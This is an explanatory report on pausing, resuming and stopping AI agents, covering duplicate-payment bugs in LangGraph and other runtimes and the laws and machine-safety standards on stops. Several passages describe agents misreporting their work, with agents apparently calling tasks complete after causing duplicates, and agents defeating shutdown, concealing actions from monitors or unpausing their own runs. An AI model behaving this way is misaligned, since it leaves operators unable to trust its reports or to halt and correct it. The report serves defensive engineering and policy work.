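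Khan also ran a similar test on DBOS 2.27.0. After he killed the process at an approval, DBOS resumed the run without repeating the earlier effect. It followed a different answer when he deliberately created a second branch, and it ignored a stray duplicate. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval, but that would hardly matter when the approver takes days to answer.

### A second answer that changes nothing

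Suppose the manager approves the $4,000 payment and then notices that the invoice should be for $400. An employee goes back to the checkpoint where the agent asked for approval and resumes the run with the corrected amount. In LangGraph, the agent would probably pay $4,000 again.

Khan found this in all five LangGraph releases he tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. The program answered "yes" to an approval request, then returned to the same checkpoint and answered "no". LangGraph stored the second answer but acted on the first. He repeated the test with two Claude models and a real tool that required approval. In all 80 runs, the agent acted on the old decision, and the external ledger recorded the tool running a second time with the old value.

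The fault is a side effect of a sensible design. When LangGraph restarts a node, it first checks for an answer already stored for that node and uses it instead of the new one. The same rule makes it harmless to send an identical answer again.

Advice on this problem may also be unreliable. A reply in the forum thread *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume*, about the JavaScript version, recommends a resume map, which links each answer to its question. Khan tried this in Python and still got the first answer. The reply also suggests using `updateState` to create an edited copy of the state, but developers should test this before relying on it. REMIT, Khan's add-on for LangGraph, hides the old answer when a caller explicitly returns to an earlier checkpoint, and the run then follows the new answer.

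Even if the correction worked, it wouldn't cancel the first payment. The employee should ask the provider for a refund before starting a second branch, because the new branch would pay $400 on top of the $4,000 already paid.

### One approval and several payments

A manager might click "approve" twice and reach two different web servers, or the approval program might resend the answer because it hadn't received a reply. LangGraph ignores the second copy if it arrives after the run has finished, but can act on both if it is still processing the first when the second arrives.

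Khan measured this with several processes that shared a database and all answered the same approval. He used *k* = 2, 3, 4, 8 or 16 processes, four settings for how far apart they started (up to 25 milliseconds), and two databases. He ran each of the 40 combinations ten times. Each run had one approval, so the action should have happened 400 times in total. It happened 2,628 times. If every process had acted in every run, the total would have been

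(2 + 3 + 4 + 8 + 16) × 4 × 2 × 10 = 2,640

Nearly every process that delivered the approval therefore performed the action. When sixteen processes started together, all sixteen performed it in every run, and none reported an error. On a second machine, with only one processor core, the action happened 1,342 times instead of the 320 times Khan expected.

With two processes, the purchase goes wrong like this:

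1. The first process loads the checkpoint, finds the approval waiting, and starts the payment.
2. The second process loads the same checkpoint. The first hasn't yet saved the fact that it has used the approval, so the second also finds it waiting.
3. The second process starts another payment.
4. Both processes finish and save their results, and the thread afterwards shows only one branch.

The database protects each separate read and write, but LangGraph doesn't read the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible operation. The approval stays available until the payment node finishes, so a slow payment leaves more time for a duplicate. Khan tested this by adding a delay to the action. The table shows how many times the action happened on average when four processes answered one approval.

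| Delay before the action | All start together | Starts up to 0.1 s apart | Up to 0.5 s | Up to 1 s | Up to 3 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

If the payment provider takes two seconds to reply and the approval program sends the approval again after one, the company could pay $8,000. Four copies of the approval could cost it $16,000. The default queue on LangChain's hosted server should prevent these duplicate payments, but the open-source library has no such queue.

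A related problem arises when an operator freezes a worker's process and someone resumes the run elsewhere. The forum post *A checkpointer that accepts two concurrent writers still scores conformance_level = FULL* describes a test in which a developer froze one worker during a model call, let a second worker take over the thread and finish, and then unfroze the first. The first worker's version became the latest state of the thread, although the second had already returned a different answer to its caller. Neither worker reported an error. LangGraph's storage test suite had rated this setup fully conformant because it only tests one writer.

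The developer used a single machine and didn't look at external effects, but the test suggests that freezing a process is a poor way to pause an agent. If a colleague continued the purchase on another machine and someone later unfroze the original worker, that worker would continue from its old state and might pay the supplier again.

### Claiming the approval before the payment

Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before starting the payment. The database accepts only one claim for each checkpoint of a thread, so one process continues and the others get an error.

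His first version made the claim when LangGraph saved the manager's answer. This failed because LangGraph saves the answer in the background while the node is already running, so the losing process got its error only after it had performed the action. The second version makes the claim when a process loads the checkpoint, before the node starts. With this version, the action happened exactly once in each of ten runs on each database. The repair also worked in ten runs with the two processes on different machines.

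REMIT includes this repair, but developers have to switch it on. LangGraph loads a checkpoint the same way whether a program is continuing the run or only inspecting it. An operator who opened the paused purchase to check the supplier could therefore use up the claim, and the manager's approval might then fail. Programs that only inspect a thread need an extra setting to prevent this. Khan hasn't tested the repair during a network failure. Developers should also find out how to release a claim if the process holding it crashes before it pays.

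### Keys that stop a second payment

An idempotency key built from the invoice number lets the payment provider ignore a duplicate request, whichever process sends it. If the payment node generates a random key each time it starts, four processes would send four different keys, and the provider would make four payments. The provider has to store the key until the run resumes, so before a long pause a company should check how long the provider keeps keys.

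Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how much keys help when an agent can't tell whether its action took effect. Agents worked with simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks, while Li caused timeouts, errors and repeated deliveries. Across four models, duplicates occurred in 28% of tests when only a few actions accepted a key and in 4% when all did. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried. Keys may help less at a real company, because the simulated services always handled them correctly.

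Without a key, a developer might have the resumed agent check with the provider before paying again. Li proves that this isn't always enough. Suppose the payment request times out at 10:00:00. At 10:00:30, the agent checks, finds no payment, and sends a new request. But the first request is only slow and reaches the provider at 10:01:30. The provider's records look the same during the check whether the first request is late or lost, so an agent that always completes the payment after a lost request will pay twice if the first request is late enough.

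In tests of this kind, the six strongest models caused a duplicate 56% of the time. Waiting before the check helps only if the wait is long enough. When Li let requests arrive up to two hours late, a one-hour wait still left duplicates in 16% of tests.

Checking the provider's records before retrying a payment is more reliable after a long pause. If the payment request timed out on Friday and someone resumes the agent on Monday, the request has almost certainly arrived or failed by then, so the records should show whether the payment went through. The check is least reliable just after a crash, when an automatic recovery job would probably run it.

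The agent's report is poor evidence of whether it caused a duplicate. Agents declared the task complete in 90% of the tests in which they had caused a duplicate, so the company should compare its invoices with the provider's records.

Some services, such as the company's mail server, may not accept keys. An effect that uses one of these services, like the purchasing agent's email, then needs its own node before the approval. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complains that this means splitting many nodes in two. The developer found an internal flag that shows whether a node is resuming, but LangGraph also sets it during ordinary retries, so it can't replace a separate checkpoint.

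### Approvals that have gone out of date

Even a single payment may be wrong if its approval is old. Suppose the manager approves the $4,000 on Friday, an operator pauses the agent before it pays, and a colleague resumes it three weeks later. By then, the supplier may have raised its price or sold the goods, or the company may have lowered the manager's spending limit. The saved state would still contain the approval and the old price. Wu and colleagues find that a faithfully restored run can rely on approvals or checks that are no longer valid.

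LangChain advises developers to read the price, stock and policy again after a long interrupt, before the agent acts. The payment node has to do this itself. A developer could save the supplier, amount and bank account with each approval, along with an expiry time, and have the node check them just before it pays. If any of the details have changed or the approval has expired, the node requests approval from the manager again. LangGraph 1.2.12 and later can reject an answer that lacks a required field, such as the amount, but that check doesn't show whether the answer is still current.

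An answer can also end up attached to the wrong question. If a node contains several questions, LangGraph matches saved answers to them by order. Suppose the payment node contains a question about accepting the shipping cost, used only if that cost is above $100, followed by a question about approving the payment. On Friday, shipping costs $120, so the manager sees the shipping question first. By the time the manager says yes, the cost has fallen to $90. The node restarts from the start and skips the shipping question, so LangGraph applies the "yes" to the payment question instead. The agent pays the $4,000 although the manager has approved only the shipping cost. LangChain warns developers not to skip questions conditionally for this reason. Giving each question its own node would also avoid the problem.

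When a company keeps approvals in a separate system, LangChain recommends treating the resume call only as a sign that someone has returned. The node then looks up the approval in that system and waits again if it is still pending. If the price has changed, the agent has to submit a new request instead of editing the old one. If a manager withdrew the approval on Sunday, a colleague who resumed the run on Monday wouldn't trigger the payment. The approval system also has to mark each approval as used in the same operation that checks it. Otherwise, two processes could both find it valid and both pay.

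## What laws and machine-safety standards require of a stop

A company that resumes the purchasing agent on an outdated approval probably won't break any law written for AI, though it may lose $4,000. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies what people must preserve during a stop or when a system may operate again.

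Even seven is a generous count. California's AI Transparency Act qualifies because a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. One of two Korean acts qualifies because a minister can order a company to end a violation of its safety duties. Only three of the seven laws provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. They are Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, the EU AI Act, and the older of the two Korean acts. (Perez left out laws on particular activities, such as driving, and thinks the survey is probably not exhaustive.)

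Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, legal authority was missing in 506 cases and technical means in 126. Among agentic systems, legal authority was missing in 5 cases and technical means in 30. A legal right to order a stop may therefore achieve little for agents unless someone has built a working way to stop them. This evidence is weak because the agentic group is small and includes vehicles and robots. Perez also overrode the models in five of the 24 cases he checked on which both agreed.

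### The EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk AI system to build in a stop button or similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". The organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, assigns a person to oversee it, and that person must be able to use the button.

This duty doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants normally would be.

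The Act's wording doesn't require the person to end a run permanently or delete its state. Its verb for using the button is "interrupt", which suggests that the system might continue. A resumable pause could therefore comply, but this is an interpretation. The Act doesn't define "safe state", and Perez found no other instrument that does.

Suppose the recruitment agent is about to reject 200 applicants by email, and its overseer notices that it has misread their qualifications. If she pauses the run before the first email and no timer can resume it, that state seems safe. It doesn't seem safe if a timer will resume the run on Monday and send the emails. If she terminates the run while a worker is sending the emails, the run is closed, but the system arguably hasn't come to a halt. On this reading, the safety of a stop depends on the work and triggers that remain, and only indirectly on whether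 the run is paused or terminated.

Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, adds that a system shouldn't be able to override its built-in constraints. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties. Still, a design that lets an agent access its worker's key and unpause its own run would be hard to defend.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the supplier and the national authority and "suspend the use of that system" if they have reason to think that a high-risk system may present a risk even when they follow its instructions. "Suspend" allows them to resume use later. But the duty covers all use of the system, so a company that terminates one run and leaves future runs scheduled hasn't met it. Pausing every run and every schedule would come closer to what the article requires.

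The Act has no special rule on what to keep after a stop, but deployers of a high-risk system must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a Temporal event history counts as such a log, the 72-hour default retention period on a self-hosted server and the 90-day maximum on Temporal Cloud are both too short. A deployer using Temporal Cloud would have to export the histories.

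Public authorities can order a company to act on a risky AI system, but they cannot stop the system themselves. A national authority can make the company correct, withdraw or recall the system, usually within fifteen working days, and a recall can include disabling its use. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

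### Emergency shutdown in Korea and suspension in Vietnam

Under Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, an "emergency shutdown" means stopping both the operation of the technology and the services provided with it to outsiders. The Minister of Science and ICT can recommend, but not require, that companies prepare for one. The head of any central government agency can request a shutdown when it is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

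An agent that pays the wrong supplier wouldn't meet this condition, but one that controls drug pumps in a hospital might. Since the purpose is to avert imminent harm, a pause would probably comply if it reliably lasts until the danger has passed. A pause that lets a worker finish delivering the wrong dose would defeat that purpose. Article 60 doesn't cover how an emergency ends, who decides that it has, or which records to keep.

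Perez doubts the power would work in a real emergency, because it belongs to every agency and no institution is set up to use it. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision on research funding.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the clearest about temporary stops. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system. The authorities can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment. The law therefore provides for a resumable stop. The reassessment option suggests that someone should check the system before it returns to use, but the law doesn't require this check first.

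A Chinese regulation on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, has the closest thing to a preservation rule. Since July 2026, a provider that discovers a major security threat has had to limit the service's functions or stop the service, and store "the relevant records", which the regulation doesn't list.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on 23 July. By early October, according to Perez, it had one cosponsor and was with a House subcommittee. Under the sponsor's text of 13 July, companies would have to maintain the ability to take four measures:

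1. Stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use.
4. Shut the system down.

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million, and companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It could therefore apply to the company that provides the purchasing agent's model, but not to an ordinary company that uses the agent.

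The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident". These incidents include interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, a system concealing its actions from a monitor, a loss of human control, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

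A resumable pause would probably satisfy an order to suspend but perhaps not an order to shut down. The bill defines neither "suspend" nor "shut down", but it lists them as separate steps in a graduated response. The Office of Congressman Lieu also describes the response as running from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. Lawyers usually assume that different terms in one text mean different things.

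For an agent in a durable runtime, the first measure could work like a pause. Suppose the government orders the model company to stop inference while the purchasing agent is running in Temporal. The agent's next call to the model fails, and by default Temporal retries it without limit unless the code treats the error as permanent. If inference returns three weeks later, the next attempt succeeds and the purchase continues without anyone at the purchasing company deciding to resume it. Any payment the model had already requested could have gone through in the meantime, because stopping the model doesn't stop the workers.

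Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt an agentic system: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. None of the forty instruments requires a coordinated stop at several of them.

The Kill Switch Act would require a company under an order to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its telemetry, and to confirm that it has carried out the order. The government would then verify this through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review. The duty to preserve evidence doesn't clearly extend to checkpoints and event histories on customers' servers, although an investigator might need these to learn what an agent did.

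The bill has no equivalent procedure for restarting. An order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for resuming. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, that would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Both are ways to challenge the order, and neither is designed for a company that accepts it and later wants to show that it has fixed the problem. Restarting without permission would violate the order, which could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

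### California's "full shutdown"

California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Perez, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself, and all derivatives under the developer's control.

"Full" describes how much has to stop, not for how long. A developer who stopped everything in May and resumed in June could have met the definition, because it didn't require deleting the weights or promising never to use them again. Pausing one agent while other copies of the model kept running would not have been enough, though the definition didn't cover copies outside the developer's control.

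Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry out a full shutdown. They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary is to consider the same risk.

The second column of this table summarises the wording of the provisions, and the third is interpretation.

| Provision | What has to stop | Would a resumable pause comply? | What someone must keep |
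| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The system, in a safe state | Probably, if no remaining work or trigger can cause harm | Logs, under a general duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer's use of the system | Yes, if it covers every run and schedule | Logs, under a general duty |
| Korea, Article 60 | The technology and services based on it | Probably, if it lasts until the danger has passed | Nothing specific |
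| Vietnam, Article 12 | The system | Yes | A record of the incident |
| China, 2026 measures, Article 24 | The service or some of its functions | Probably | "Relevant records" |
| US Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Depends on the order | Yes for a suspension, doubtful for a shutdown | Weights and telemetry |
| California S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | Training, the model and its derivatives | Only if it covers all of them | Nothing in the definition |

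None of these provisions names a person who may restart the system.

### How Claude Fable 5 came back

Claude Fable 5's return shows what restart conditions can look like when no law sets them. Anthropic withdrew the model in June 2026, three days after releasing it, because of the US government's order on foreign nationals. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, meant for selected cyber-defenders.

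Anthropic first blocked the bypass the government had pointed to. According to Perez, the government validated this fix before access returned in stages, the last on 1 July. No statute required any of these steps. The government has not published its directive or stated its legal basis, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic had to prove or who made the final decision. Anthropic also disputed the reason for the stop, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable capabilities.

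Aviation has a more open procedure. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration immediately grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, before investigators had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could continue only to their next planned landing, much as a LangGraph drain lets the current superstep finish. The agency lifted the order in November 2020 and issued a public directive listing the corrections each aircraft needed "before further flight". Return to service also involved new pilot training and a review of the changed software.

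The grounding had no end date, and aircraft could return once their owners had removed the known risk, even if the accident investigation was unfinished. A company could set a similar condition for its paused purchasing agents. Before any further payment, somebody would have to correct the supplier, check the saved conversation for hidden instructions, and obtain a new approval. The condition would apply to every paused run, because an old checkpoint can still contain the wrong supplier after the program is fixed.

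Perez proposes that emergency stop orders state their reasons, set conditions for resuming, and specify who can certify that a company has met those conditions. The orders would also expire after a short period unless the authority renews them, which protects companies from orders that officials forget to lift. But if an order lapses, a waiting agent could continue before anybody has checked it, so the company would still need its own rule for when the agent can resume.

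### Stop categories for machines

Factories have dealt with the same problem for decades, because a machine that starts unexpectedly can kill the person repairing it. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. The last two columns are an interpretation.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Nearest command for an agent | Where they differ |
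| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | Terminate | A payment under way can still go through |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | Cancel, followed by terminate | The agent's code can ignore the cancel |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | Pause | Timers and approvals can still restart the agent |

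An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on the machine's risks. Category 0 suits a saw that stops safely without power, while category 1 suits a machine that needs power to brake or to release a heavy load gently. Category 2 isn't allowed because it leaves the power on, so a fault or stray command could restart the machine. By analogy, simply pausing an agent is a normal way to interrupt its work but not an emergency stop.

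*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery similarly distinguishes a normal stop, which ends with the energy supply cut off, from an operational stop, which may leave it on. In an operational stop, the machine's controls must monitor and maintain the stop. For a paused agent, the equivalent would be an alert when someone tries to unpause it or when a timer is about to run out.

An agent's access to the payment provider and the mail server seems a better equivalent of a machine's power than electricity, because the agent can't do much harm without that access. Electricity fits poorly because a run can wait in a database without any. If an operator pauses the run and revokes the agent's access, the result resembles a category 1 stop, even though the checkpoint remains. Terminating the run removes less power if a worker that is still active keeps the run's tokens.

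### Releasing a stop and starting again

According to the European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)*, most machines in the EU need at least one emergency stop device, usually a mushroom-shaped button. The button stays engaged until someone deliberately releases it, typically by twisting or pulling. Under both EU machinery law and ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, releasing the button must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. Someone then has to start it with a separate control.

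In the runtimes, one command usually both releases the stop and restarts the work. A colleague who unpauses a Temporal run just to look at it therefore also restarts it. Pausing a pending payment activity as well comes closer to the machine rule, because the activity then needs a separate command to resume. A developer can also have the payment step check that a person has approved it since the run resumed.

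Machines must not start unexpectedly when power returns after a failure. But durable runtimes are designed to resume a run after its process dies, even if an operator killed the process on purpose.

EU machinery law allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without a person, provided this creates no danger. The same test seems sensible for agents. An agent that compiles a weekly sales report could resume by itself after a crash, but an agent that was about to pay an invoice could wait for someone to check whether the payment had already gone out.

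### Who may remove the lock

An emergency stop doesn't protect a worker who has to reach inside a machine, because anybody could release the button. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers this situation in its lockout standard, 29 CFR 1910.147. Before the repair, workers must disconnect the machine from its energy sources and put personal locks on the disconnecting devices. They must also release stored energy, such as that in a compressed spring, and verify that the machine has no power.

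Normally, only the worker who attached a lock may remove it. The standard has an exception for a worker who isn't available, but the employer must have a written procedure and trained staff for it, and must do three things:

1. Verify that the worker isn't on the site.
2. Make all reasonable efforts to tell them that somebody has removed the lock.
3. Make sure they know this before they return to work.

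This would suit the named hold on a suspect purchase. If the lead investigator is on holiday, a deputy could lift the hold under a written procedure, try to reach the investigator, and leave a notice for the investigator to see before working on the case again. The OSHA rule doesn't require the absent worker's consent. For a purchase with possible hidden instructions, the company might also want to require the deputy to read the investigator's notes first.

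When several people work on a machine, each attaches a lock, and the machine can't start until every lock is removed. A company could do the same for an agent that both the security team and the finance department are examining. With Temporal's pause, the first person to finish can resume the run while others are still examining the agent.

Under the standard, push buttons and selector switches don't count as disconnecting devices because they only act on the control circuit. A pause is more like one of these switches than a lock, since anyone with `Write` permission can reverse it. Revoking the payment token, or having the payment service refuse the run's requests, is more like disconnecting the energy.

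Perez recounts an accident in which a stopped machine wasn't properly secured. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The hand brakes couldn't hold it alone, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept pressurized. That locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, and the air slowly leaked away. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canada then ordered railways to protect the cabs of unattended locomotives from intruders and to remove the reversers, the handles that set the direction of travel.

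The firefighters had followed railway instructions. A paused purchase might likewise stay unpaid only because of a hidden condition, such as the approval program being offline. A technician who repaired that program would release the payment without knowing the purchase existed.

### Where the comparison with machines fails

A factory lock works because it holds one particular machine. An agent's state can be copied, and a new run can receive the same instructions while the original stays locked. A hold on an agent therefore has to apply to every run of the task, and factory locks offer no model for that.

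Cutting a machine's power stops most of what it can do, and workers can find and release any stored energy that remains. The purchasing agent acts through other companies' services, and once the payment provider has its request, the provider can process it even if the agent has stopped. EU machinery law extends stop controls to connected equipment if leaving that equipment running would be dangerous. A production line's manufacturer can wire its parts to the same stop button, but the purchasing company can't add a stop control to its bank's systems.

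Perez suggests delaying when certain actions become final, for example by holding a transfer before settlement. If the bank held the agent's payment for two hours, the operator could still withdraw it after the stop. The delay would also hold up every legitimate payment, so Perez would limit it to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait.

The worker who holds the key to a personal lock is the person the machine could injure, so they have the strongest motive not to remove the lock too early. An investigator who pauses an agent's purchase is in no such danger, and may face pressure from a factory that needs the parts. The case for giving the investigator sole control over the restart therefore depends on what they know about the fault, so recording the reason for the stop matters more for an agent than for a machine.

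As Perez puts it, a train resists a stop only through its momentum, while a capable agent could work out how a stop functions and act to defeat it. An agent's stop control needs protection from accidents and careless people, as a factory button does, but it also has to be out of the agent's reach. The records that a person will read before deciding whether to restart the agent have to be out of its reach too.
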